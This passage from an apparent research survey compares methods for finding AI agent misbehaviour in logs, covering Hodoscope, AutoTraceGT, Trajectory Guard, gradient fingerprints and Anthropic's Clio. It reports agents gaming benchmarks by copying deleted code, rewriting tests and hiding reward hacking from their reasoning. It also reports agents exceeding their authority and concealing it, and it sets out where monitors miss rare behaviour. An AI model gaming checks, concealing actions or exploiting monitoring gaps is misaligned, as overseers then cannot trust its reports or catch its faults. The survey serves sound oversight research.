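An operator without a trusted set could still fit a detector to the unfiltered log and treat the result as normal. For Mahalanobis distance, the cost of doing so is easy to calculate. Suppose the anomalies make up a share $\eta$ of the log and all lie $\delta$ standard deviations from the normal records in the same direction. They pull the estimated mean towards themselves and inflate the estimated variance, so their distance from the mean in that direction is only

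$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,\delta}{\sqrt{1+\eta(1-\eta)\,\delta^2}} \;<\; \sqrt{\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}}.$$

With a clean reference, the distance would be $\delta$, which has no upper limit, but with an unfiltered log the distance is bounded, however extreme the anomalies are.

The ceiling matters most when records have many dimensions. For Gaussian data with 4,096 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of normal records has a standard deviation of about 90, and anomalies have to stand out against that variation. The last column below gives the highest AUC possible, even with unlimited data.

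| Share of anomalies in the log | Greatest distance in their direction | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31.6 | about 1.00 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.78 |
| 5% | 4.4 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.53 |

Dropping the trusted set barely weakens this detector when a single kind of misbehaviour occurs in one run in a thousand, but makes it almost useless when that kind occurs in one run in twenty. The effect depends on how common each kind is, so fifty unrelated kinds at 0.1% each would weaken the detector far less than a single kind at 5%.

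Other detectors tolerate contamination better. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tested contamination on one backdoored image model, where the average-correlation score had an AUC of 0.984 with a clean trusted set. The AUC fell to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the anomalies. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference. A small decline makes sense for an average, because 5% of the reference images can contribute only 5% of the score.

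A variant of the score averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest result. It did better than the plain average with a clean reference set (0.997) but worse at 5% contamination (0.878). The model assigns triggered images to a single class, so 125 of them among 2,500 trusted images would make up about a third of that class's references. A small share of contamination overall can therefore be a large share of the references a detector uses.

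Even at 5%, this reference was much cleaner than the test data, nearly half of which carried the trigger. When a log serves as its own reference, there is no such contrast, because $p^+$ is then the same as $p$ and the ratio $p(x)/p^+(x)$ equals 1 for every record.

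## Can clustering find misbehaviour in agent transcripts?

Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope to compare groups of agent transcripts, and used it to find a previously unreported flaw in a benchmark. Comparing one group with another can provide a contrast that is missing when a log serves as its own reference. Transcripts are also easier to obtain than activations, because a company that rents a model can usually record what an agent did but not what the model's layers computed.

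### From actions to a map

Hodoscope treats each tool call and its output as a separate record. A language model rewrites the record in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its probable reason. For example, a command that prints 21 lines of a file in Django, a web framework, becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic". The prompt forbids the names of libraries, files and functions, and requires the model to describe failed actions as failures. Zhong and colleagues adjusted the prompt on 19 ordinary actions until similar actions in different codebases had similar embeddings.

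An embedding model then turns each summary into 3,072 numbers. t-SNE, an algorithm for drawing high-dimensional data, uses these numbers to place the actions on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. To keep large groups from dominating the map, the program duplicates actions from the smaller groups before drawing it and discards the duplicates afterwards.

Next, the program estimates how densely each group $g$ occupies each point $p$ of the map. It places a small bell-shaped bump on every action in the group and averages the bumps to get $\hat f_g(p)$. With $K$ groups, the density difference is

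$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p).$$

It is positive where group $g$ is denser than the average of the other groups. Each group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so a group of 26,000 actions can be compared with a group of 7,000.

In Hodoscope, a reviewer sees clusters as clumps on the map. The method never assigns actions to clusters, so strictly speaking it doesn't cluster. Its density differences are closely connected to mutual information, since they are zero everywhere, for every group, exactly when an action's position on the map carries no information about its group. Mutual information measures the dependence between position and group as a single number, while the map shows which actions it comes from.

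Subtracting densities gives more weight to common habits than to rare ones. Suppose two regions of the map have the same area. One contains 30% of a model's actions and 25% of the other models' actions, all of them file reading. The other contains 1% of the model's actions, all of them misuse of a password, and none of the other models' actions. The difference is five percentage points for the harmless file reading but only one for the misuse. A ratio of densities would rank the misuse first, but ratios are unreliable where a group has few actions.

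The reviewer can explore the map by hand or follow a suggested order. The order begins with the most over-represented action in the group under review. After that, the program repeatedly adds the action with the highest score,

$$\text{score}(i) = w\big(\Delta_g(x_i)\big)\cdot \min_{j\in S}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,$$

where $x_i$ is the action's position, $S$ is the set of actions already chosen and $w$ rescales the density difference to between 0 and 1. Once the reviewer has seen one example of file reading, its neighbours score low because they are so close to it, and the order moves on to another distinctive region. This partly makes up for the preference for common habits.

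### Three sets of transcripts

Zhong and colleagues applied Hodoscope to over 63,000 actions by coding agents on three benchmarks.

The new flaw was in Commit0, which tests whether agents can write software libraries. The benchmark removes most of the code from a real repository and asks the agent to write it again. But the original set-up kept the repository's version history, so an agent could look up the deleted code and copy it. When the researchers compared MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models, they noticed a clump of version-history commands that was much denser for MiniMax-M2.5. They read a few of these actions and found that the agent was copying the original code.

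Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, describes the repair. OpenHands, which uses Commit0 in a public ranking of models, now copies each repository without its earlier history. It then ran the affected models again:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
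| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer tasks and each of the others solved two fewer. A drop of two could be partly chance, and DeepSeek's model became faster. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger, because its running time nearly quadrupled once it had to write the code itself, and the researchers had seen it copying.

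On ImpossibleBench, agents get coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating. GPT-5's actions on these tasks were compared with its actions on the original, solvable versions. The map showed several clumps of cheating actions, in which the agent rewrote the tests, added special cases to the program, or added hidden variables that tracked what a test was doing. In one of these actions, the agent replaced the expected value in a test, as in the billing example.

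The last case was a known flaw in an evaluation of the coding model iQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench, where agents fix real software bugs. Outdated software images had left future fixes visible in the version history. Compared with four other models, iQuest had a distinct clump of commands that listed this history, though these were only 79 of its 4,006 actions. Zhong and colleagues report that they found the clump without using prior knowledge of the flaw.

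These commands look innocent individually. When the researchers showed one to Claude Opus 4.6, the model called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after they described the exploit. This test used a single action without the rest of its transcript, so it is little evidence of how well judges do in general.

Each discovery took less than ten minutes and required reading at most 12 actions. But the reviewers had built the tool themselves, and nobody has reported how long an outside analyst would need.

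### What the comparison group contributes

Zhong and colleagues measured the benefit of each part of Hodoscope by counting how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour. They confirmed cases with strict rules, such as counting any edit to a test file on ImpossibleBench as misbehaviour. The figures below are means and standard deviations over ten runs, each using a random half of the actions.

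| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope with a comparison group | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Density within the group, no comparison | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| Distance from actions already seen, no density | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| HDBSCAN with a comparison group | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
| Random | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |
| *Share of actions that were misbehaviour* | *17.3%* | *1.1%* | *3.3%* |

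With a comparison group, the reviewer reached a confirmed case within about four actions on every benchmark, after reading less than 5% as much text as an average transcript contains. This assumes that the reviewer recognises the first case on sight. On ImpossibleBench and iQuest, the first 20 actions contained only 1.2 and 1.3 confirmed cases on average, so a reviewer who missed the first would often find no other among those 20.

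Ranking by density within the group is the strictly reference-free version, because it uses neither labels nor other groups. It did almost as well as the full method on Commit0 and iQuest, but little better than random order on ImpossibleBench. The gap between 62 and 91 could easily be chance, since the standard error of the mean of 62 is about 23. The test also gave the method some help, because the experimenters had already picked out the group that contained the misbehaviour.

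The method works without a comparison group when misbehaviour is frequent and repetitive. It ranks actions from dense regions first, and a distance term then moves it to the next dense clump. On Commit0, more than a sixth of MiniMax-M2.5's actions exploited the version history, so the first action in the ranking was a case of copying. On iQuest, the exploit was less common, but its commands were so alike that they still formed a dense clump. On ImpossibleBench, test edits were only 1.1% of the actions, and larger clumps of ordinary work ranked ahead of them.

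This is the reverse of the low-density rule, which flags isolated records as suspicious. Ordering by distance alone is closer to that rule, because it repeatedly selects actions unlike any the reviewer has seen. On all three benchmarks, it found misbehaviour more slowly on average than random order did, because the agents kept reusing tricks that worked. The low-density rule might well do better on an agent that steals one password in a million actions, but none of these benchmarks includes such a case.

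The HDBSCAN version also used a comparison group. The researchers fitted HDBSCAN to the other groups' positions on the flat map and measured how firmly each action from the group under review belonged to one of the resulting clusters. They then ranked the actions from worst fit to best. HDBSCAN also needs a minimum cluster size, which the researchers chose for each benchmark using the labels. The best values were 128, 256 and 2, so an operator without labels would have had no good way to choose.

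Even with this advantage, HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope in every comparison and took three times as long as random order on iQuest. Zhong and colleagues explain that HDBSCAN ranks any action outside the other groups' clusters highly, whether it is a one-off or part of a repeated pattern, whereas Hodoscope looks for places where one group is dense and the others are sparse. The result doesn't show how HDBSCAN would do on a single group, or on the full embeddings rather than the map.

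### The effect of summarising first

When Hodoscope embedded the raw text of each action instead of a summary, the mean rank of the first confirmed case worsened from 1 to 3 on Commit0, from 4 to 8 on ImpossibleBench and from 3 to 31 on iQuest. The iQuest result was no better than random order, so the summaries mattered as much there as the algorithm did.

The quality of the summariser mattered much less. With GPT-4o-mini and an older embedding model, both from 2024, the ranks were 2, 2 and 4. This is useful for large logs because summarising accounts for most of the cost. The default models cost about $35 for the 11,855 actions in the iQuest comparison, or roughly $3,000 per million actions.

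A summary can still hide the detail that makes an action wrong, as with the billing edit, so a reviewer has to read the transcripts behind a suspicious clump. Zhong and colleagues prompted the summariser to ignore any instructions inside the action, but they did not test agents that tried to make their actions look ordinary.

### Where comparison fails

Hodoscope can miss very rare habits, as well as those that all the groups share. Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehaviour in only one or a few runs may not form a visible clump.

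Harmless differences between groups would probably cause more trouble in a deployment log than they did on the benchmarks. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, different models worked on the same tasks, so most differences came from the models. On ImpossibleBench, the model stayed the same and the experimenters changed the tasks in one known way. An operator who compares this month's log with last month's, or one customer's agents with another's, would also find every difference in what people asked the agents to do.

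Methods that look for dense groups tend to lose rare behaviour. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) studies 250,706 deviations in agent skills, which are packages that extend what an agent can do. It has a language model restate each deviation in a sentence or two, then embeds the restatements and clusters them with HDBSCAN. HDBSCAN put 164,082 of the deviations into 137 clusters and left the other 35% as noise. A reviewer who reads only the clusters would miss the noise, which is where one-off misbehaviour is most likely to be.

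### Using the findings to improve a judge

Once a reviewer has found a new kind of cheating, a language model can search for more of it. Zhong and colleagues picked six examples from the ImpossibleBench map and added them to the prompt of a judge that reads whole transcripts. The prompt already included the rule that changing tests was never acceptable. The table gives the AUC and the share of cheating caught when the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest runs.

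| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples | Caught without examples | Caught with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86% | 58% |

The examples helped the two weak judges and harmed the strongest one. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a strong judge already recognises these patterns, and that the examples may make it focus on them and reason less for itself. They did not vary the number or choice of examples, so a different six might have done less harm. The strongest judge reached an AUC of 0.967 without any examples, so clustering adds little when people already know how to describe the cheating. It is more useful for cases like the version-history commands, which the judge had no reason to suspect.

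Judges detect misbehaviour better when they can compare transcripts. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, collected 517 artificial coding transcripts. Of these, 249 were honest and the rest contained reward hacking, meaning that the agent earned a high score without doing the intended work. GPT-5.2 reached an F1 score of 45% when it read the transcripts one at a time and 63% when it read several together, without being told which were honest. A larger share of honest transcripts made detection easier, presumably because the cheating then stood out more. The largest batches held only ten transcripts because several of the models could not take in more text at once, so someone with a million transcripts would still have to decide which ones to group together.

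### Methods with more supervision

Other recent systems also group or score transcripts, but none of them groups by mutual information. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoTraceGT, which has language models sort behaviour into categories. Advani trained a detector called Trajectory Guard on good runs. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) cluster a model's gradients in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*.

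| Method | What it examines | What it needs besides the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | Single actions | A comparison group |
| Hodoscope without comparison | Single actions | Nothing for the ranking |
| HDBSCAN version of Hodoscope | Single actions | A comparison group, and labels to choose the cluster size |
| AutoTraceGT | Whole runs | Whether each run succeeded or failed |
| Trajectory Guard | Whole runs | 5,752 good runs, and labelled anomalies to set the threshold |
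| Gradient fingerprints | Written reasoning | The model's weights, and labels for 32 examples |

### Categories written by language models

AutoTraceGT automates grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers build categories from their data instead of choosing them in advance. It works in four steps:

1. In open coding, a language model reads one run at a time and gives each notable piece of behaviour a label of two to five words, with a quotation as evidence.
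2. In axial coding, a model groups the labels from a batch of 30 runs into categories and marks each category according to whether its runs succeeded, failed or did both.
3. Another model adds the new categories to a running list, merging them with existing ones wherever it can. The process stops when fewer than a fifth of its changes in two consecutive rounds are new categories.
4. A final model writes an account of how the categories fit together.

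Lu and colleagues compared AutoTraceGT's categories with lists of failure types that human experts had compiled for three benchmarks. AutoTraceGT recovered 75.0% of the types for household tasks in a text-based simulation, 73.7% for general research questions and 90.9% for online shopping. When a model read as many runs as would fit in its context and wrote the categories in one pass, the figures were 60.0%, 54.5% and 63.6%. GPT-5 decided which categories matched, and two human annotators agreed with it reasonably well. They also checked the 17 categories that matched nothing on the experts' lists and judged that all of them described real behaviour, though not always a cause of failure. One of these categories was announcing a new plan and never carrying it out.

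These are good results for describing how agents fail, but failing at a task is different from misbehaving. All the runs in this test were known failures. When MiniMax-M2.5 copied its answers on Commit0, the benchmark counted those runs as successes, so an analyst who read only failures would have missed them.

AutoTraceGT is also likely to miss rare behaviour. With GPT-5-mini, it stopped after three to six batches (90 to 180 runs) on the three larger datasets. If one run in a thousand contains a kind of misbehaviour, a random sample of 180 runs has about a 16% chance of including any such run. The method also favours merging, which can hide rare behaviour within broader categories. On a set of coding runs, one category for faulty edits absorbed ten later proposals and grew from 9 supporting examples to 84. A few dishonest edits could easily go unnoticed in a category like that.

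Lu and colleagues also tried ordinary clustering. They embedded the first half of each run, grouped the runs into ten clusters with k-means, and trained a classifier to predict from a run's cluster whether it would eventually fail. The AUC was 0.69 on customer service tasks, 0.77 on coding and 0.62 on web browsing, compared with 0.62, 0.77 and 0.75 when the classifier used AutoTraceGT's categories instead. The clusters therefore helped predict failure, and on customer service they did so better than AutoTraceGT's categories. But the classifier learned which clusters tended to fail from thousands of runs with known outcomes, which an operator looking for unknown misbehaviour doesn't have.

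### Do standard detectors miss the meaning of agent steps?

Advani concludes that standard anomaly detectors don't capture what makes an agent's plan valid, because three of them performed poorly on averaged step embeddings. Two of the three did no better than flagging runs at random, which isn't obvious from their F1 scores. Of the 1,836 test runs, 836 were anomalous, so flagging every run would make 46% of alarms correct and give an F1 score of 0.63. The one-class support vector machine and the isolation forest both had lower F1 scores, and only 45% and 43% of their alarms were correct. For the third detector, a variational autoencoder, 86% of the alarms were correct, but it missed 43% of the anomalies.

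Trajectory Guard reached an F1 score of 0.92 on the same data. One part of its network encodes the task, and another reads the steps in order. Training brings the encodings of a task and its proper run close together and teaches the network to reconstruct valid sequences of steps. On validation data, matching runs to tasks alone gave an F1 score of 0.82, reconstruction alone gave 0.75, and the two together gave 0.92.

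The comparison doesn't show that detection without labels is hopeless, because the detectors received different inputs. Trajectory Guard received the task and the whole sequence of steps, while the standard detectors received an average, which loses the order of the steps and dilutes the odd ones. The standard detectors' weak results could therefore come from the detectors themselves, the averaging, or both.

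Trajectory Guard also has problems with real logs. Its precision and recall imply that it flags about 5% of good runs, so if one run in a thousand were anomalous, about 98% of its alarms would be false. It caught 86% and 92% of the anomalies in two outside collections of agent failures and attacks, but those contained no normal runs, so its false alarm rate there is unknown. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of more than ten, while the coding sessions in AgentLogs averaged more than 45 tool calls.

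### Clustering gradients instead of text

The text of a response may contain no trace of cheating. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to use answers leaked in the prompt, for example disguised as a problem number, while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned the leak. For each response, they computed how the model's weights would have to change to make that response more likely, and compressed this gradient into a short list of numbers. They then used k-means to split the responses into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, read the 16 responses nearest each centre and decided which cluster contained the cheating.

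The F1 score was around 80% both on programming tasks with leaked answers and on multiple-choice logic questions where the model could guess without reasoning properly. A judge that read only the written reasoning scored about 10% on the programming tasks and 40% on the logic questions. So the clusters reflected cheating that was mostly invisible in the transcript, and 32 labels were enough to identify those clusters. An operator would need the model's weights to use this method.

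On the mathematics tasks, the F1 score dropped once more than 90% of the responses were cheating, because k-means then divided the responses more evenly. Wang and colleagues consider this less important in training, where the aim is to catch cheating before it becomes dominant. In a deployment log, cheating is usually rare. If only one response in a thousand is cheating, two clusters will probably divide the honest responses between them, and the 32 responses that the expert reads may include no cheating.

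## What has clustering shown on the logs of live AI services?

Unlike a benchmark, a live service receives millions of messages a day, in which users ask for whatever they like. *Clio* (short for "Claude insights and observations"), published in December 2024, describes how Anthropic clusters a log of this kind. Anthropic has used the system to study usage and to find accounts that broke the rules. All the cases of misbehaviour it published were committed by users, not by Claude.

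### From conversations to named clusters

Clio starts with a sample of conversations and processes it in five steps:

1. An analyst picks a question, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answers it for each conversation in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other proper nouns.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into 768 numbers.
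3. K-means groups the embeddings. The number of clusters, $k$, depends on the size of the sample and can run to many thousands.
4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster. It reads 50 random answers from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside, so that the name distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours.
5. The same model builds a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time, removes duplicates and assigns each cluster to a category. A thousand clusters might lead to 100 categories, and those to 10.

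A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49, of which $45 paid for the first step.

Anthropic's researchers tried other clustering methods but found that k-means worked surprisingly well, even though conversations vary continuously instead of forming separate clumps. This continuity makes anomaly detection harder, because the size of a cluster depends partly on where k-means draws its boundaries, and a small cluster may not contain anything unusual.

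The question used in the first step largely determines what the clusters can reveal. The paper's listed questions cover the user's request, the language of the conversation, the model's task and how concerning the conversation is. None covers how the assistant did the task, so the billing run would probably be clustered with the honest repairs. An analyst could add such a question, but a two-sentence answer can hold little detail about an agent run with dozens of tool calls.

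### How accurate are the clusters?

Anthropic's staff checked each stage by hand. Half of the conversations in the first check were chosen at random, and automated safety tools had flagged the other half as potentially harmful. The later checks also covered both kinds.

| What the reviewers checked | Number checked | Accurate, random data | Accurate, flagged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of conversations | 200 | 93% | 98% |
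| Names of clusters | 183 | 99% | 96% |
| Names of broader categories | 183 | 95% | 99% |

The descriptions failed mainly on long conversations about several topics, where the model sometimes left out some of the user's requests. The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. This low error rate doesn't measure how many similar conversations ended up in other clusters, which a safety team also needs to know if it wants to find every instance of a problem.

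A second test covered the whole process. The researchers chose 20 ordinary subjects, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower topics and then write 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio clustered the conversations without seeing the 20 subjects, then received the list and assigned each cluster to the best match. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language.

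Accuracy fell to 84% on 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical subjects. The researchers attribute the drop to some overlap between the subjects and to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the analysis and the quality of the invented conversations. When Clio created its own broad categories, most were sensible, but one combined geopolitics with technical troubleshooting.

These results show that Clio can sort conversations by subject, but not that it can find rare behaviour, because each subject in the ordinary set made up about 5% of the data on average. If the set had included a subject that made up 0.1% of the data and Clio had misplaced every conversation about it, overall accuracy would have fallen by only a tenth of a percentage point.

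### What happens to rare conversations

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the program discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so that a cluster's name doesn't expose the affairs of one person or a small group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from the output of systems like Clio, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. In a sample of a million conversations, that threshold would typically hide any behaviour that occurs less than once in 20,000 conversations, even if k-means put all the instances together in one cluster with nothing else in it.

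The threshold for accounts can also hide common behaviour. If a coding agent silenced tests in thousands of runs, but only for one user with an unusual set-up, the program would discard that cluster regardless of its size.

K-means can hide rare behaviour even without a threshold. Anthropic's cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per cluster. Suppose a cluster of that size contains ten runs that silenced tests and 90 that properly fixed the build. The model that names the cluster is given 50 of the 100 descriptions, probably including about five from the bad runs, and those five may not mention the silenced tests. Even if they do, the model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the descriptions, so the analyst would see an ordinary title about fixing builds.

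For this reason, *Clio* warns that the system is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic also keeps the exact values of $k$ secret, because attackers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go undetected. In a sample of $n$ conversations, the average cluster size is $n/k$, and a campaign much smaller than that would probably share a cluster with ordinary conversations. Sampling makes small campaigns even harder to find. If a run includes one conversation in a hundred, a campaign of 500 conversations contributes only about five.

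Stronger privacy protection would hide more. *Urania* (2025) points out that earlier systems for summarising and clustering conversations had no formal privacy guarantee, and proposes a system with one, based on differential privacy. In the strict form of differential privacy, adding one conversation to the data can multiply the probability of any output by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and adding $m$ conversations can multiply it by at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection.

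Suppose that $\varepsilon = 1$ and that an analyst who sees only the protected output raises an alarm 1% of the time when there is no misbehaviour. One misbehaving conversation can raise the probability of an alarm to at most 2.7%. Raising it above 50% takes at least four such conversations, and in practice could take many more. This limit is unavoidable, because an output that reliably revealed one bad conversation could also reveal one private conversation.

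### The misuse that Clio exposed

Anthropic describes three cases in which Clio led to the removal of accounts:

- Many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. According to Anthropic's web page on *Clio*, this was a network of automated accounts producing spam, which the company identified in late September 2024.
- Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play.
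- Several accounts with heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude without permission.

The spam was a collective anomaly, since no single conversation broke the rules. Simple text matching could have missed several of these schemes because of the formats they used. Clio grouped the conversations because their meanings were similar.

The spam and role-play clusters were large, so the rule of suspecting small clusters would have missed both. Repetition made the misuse easier to find, as it did with the agents that kept reusing a trick on the benchmarks. Researchers reported in May 2026 that, in simulated traffic, clustering weak signs of misuse across accounts worked better than scoring transcripts one at a time, though the advantage shrank as benign traffic grew.

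Anthropic doesn't report how many clusters its staff reviewed, how many suspicious ones turned out to be harmless, or how much coordinated abuse Clio missed. The three cases are good evidence that clustering can expose abuse on a live service, but we can't calculate a detection rate from them.

Anthropic also used Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse. In October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer, and then clustered a large sample of conversations in which Claude had used this ability. The safety team used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations related to US politics, and Clio clustered only those. Anthropic's rules prohibit general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, and this made up most of the election activity it removed.

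Filtering the log by subject before clustering makes rare behaviour easier to find. If 1% of conversations concern politics, then a political scheme that accounts for 0.01% of the whole log accounts for 1% of the filtered set, and k-means is much more likely to put it in its own cluster. However, the analyst has to know which subject to filter for, so this doesn't help with a fault that could appear in any kind of work.

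### Exploring usage and raising alarms

Anthropic drops several of Clio's protections for user data when it runs the system for safety. Its customer help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, covers research and product analysis, for which Clio extracts only general patterns.

| | Research | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters with few conversations or accounts | Discarded | Kept |
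| Final check of cluster names for private details | Yes | No |
| Results traceable to accounts | No | Yes |
| Access to results | Analysts see clusters only | A few authorised staff, who can also read flagged conversations |
| Possible outcome | Statistics on usage | Review and removal of accounts |

The published research excludes business customers. Safety runs also cover some traffic from customers who connect their own software to Claude, but certain accounts are exempt, including trusted organisations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from retaining their data. An agent that misbehaved only inside one of those organisations would not appear in the clusters.

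Two studies of other companies' services also examined how people used them, though neither set out to detect misuse. *Clio* reports that Suri and colleagues (2024) identified 25 broad categories of use in 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. To study bias, Eloundou and colleagues (2024) identified 66 common uses in 10,000 conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Even in a safety run, staff rather than Clio identify the suspicious clusters. They read the cluster names, or colour the map of clusters by some other score, and then investigate. Anthropic takes no automated action based on a cluster alone, partly because a suspicious cluster can include innocent users.

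Anthropic came closer to using Clio as an alarm when it looked for errors in its classifiers, which are models trained to flag harmful conversations. It clustered 500,000 conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024 and had Claude rate each conversation from 1 (not concerning) to 5 (extremely concerning). Each cluster's average rating had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged, so each measure accounted for about half of the variation in the other.

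The disagreements helped to show where the classifiers went wrong. The classifiers had wrongly flagged many requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain personal details. They had also wrongly flagged programming questions related to security and discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster about role-play on sensitive themes. In this comparison, the two sets of scores provided the grounds for suspicion, and clustering showed which kinds of conversation they disagreed about.

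The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct. On the 200 conversations that staff also rated, Claude's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with theirs, which is good but leaves room for error. Averaging also hides rare cases. If one conversation in a cluster of 100 is rated 5 (extremely concerning) and the rest are rated 1, the average is 1.04. To keep its chart readable, Anthropic left out clusters with averages below 1.75. A cluster containing only 1s and 5s would appear only if nearly a fifth of its conversations were rated 5.

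Anthropic learned from Clio's findings which classifiers to improve, and Dubois and colleagues recommend a similar order of work in their April 2026 guide. Its seven steps are to define the purpose of the analysis, prepare a database of logs, explore the logs, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate the scanner and use the results. A scanner is any automated method of detecting a pattern, from a phrase search to a language model with detailed instructions.

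The third step includes automatic exploration as well as reading transcripts by hand. For automatic exploration, the guide suggests simple statistics such as the number of messages, searches for error messages, and ready-made classifiers for topic or tone. It also suggests asking a language model open-ended questions, such as whether an agent always calls its tools in the same order. A broad scanner can include an "other" category to catch patterns that nobody has listed. The guide doesn't mention clustering here, but it would fit, since it can help people find what to look for before anyone has written a definition.

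Dubois and colleagues caution that exploration alone can't provide rigorous evidence. After their keyword search for refusals proved inadequate, they built a scanner that sorted runs into four degrees of refusal. On 400 samples with human labels, it reached an F1 score of 0.998 at separating refusals from other runs. While checking the results, they noticed that some models abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, and they widened the definition of refusal to include this.

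This kind of validation requires a definite target. If a scanner is meant to detect refusals, reviewers can label a sample of runs and count the refusals it missed. They cannot do this for an open-ended search through clusters, because there is no list of what the search should have found.

### What developers have reported since

Anthropic's later reports confirm that it uses Clio in investigations, but give little detail on how much the clustering contributes. According to *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), Clio, classifiers and hierarchical summarisation helped Anthropic detect, investigate and ban the accounts in the report's case studies. In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. The case studies involved a paid influence operation with more than 100 social media bots, a tool for breaking into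 security cameras with leaked passwords, a recruitment scam, and a novice building malware.

The report doesn't say which technique found which case. Anthropic attributes each case to a single actor, whereas Clio's earlier successes with spam and role-play involved similar requests from many accounts. A classifier or an investigator may have noticed some of these actors first, and Clio may then have helped to show the extent of their activity.

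A later analysis covered 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It is also unclear whether clustering helped to find these accounts. Anthropic identified them through "a combination of automated safeguards and investigations" by its threat intelligence team, and either could have involved clustering. In response to the findings, Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its use of probes, which are simple detectors that typically read a model's internal activations. Both classifiers and probes check for known signs of misuse.

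The word "cluster" in such reports doesn't necessarily mean that an algorithm grouped the conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several "clusters" of financially motivated cybercrime. These are groups of criminals whom investigators had linked by their methods and aims, a common use of the word in threat intelligence.

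Misbehaviour by agents resembles the billing example more than misuse by customers does. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that grew out of a risk assessment for February and March 2026, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Its compilers found 18 of them in a quick review of cheating in their own tests of models' capabilities. Another 24 came from public documents, mainly Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and companies shared the other two anonymously. The compilers believe that most of the public cases occurred in real use.

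In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both exceeded its authority and tried to conceal something, but in none did it take effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs. The compilers conclude that routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents if developers applied it. That is encouraging for any method that works from logs, but nobody has run a clustering algorithm on these logs to see whether the incidents stand out. The catalogue's overview doesn't explain how anyone first noticed each incident, so it is not evidence for or against clustering.

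The catalogue also includes only incidents that somebody caught and disclosed. An agent that erased its traces would probably not appear in it, and the compilers say they can't rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or didn't report.

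## What happens when normal behaviour changes over time?

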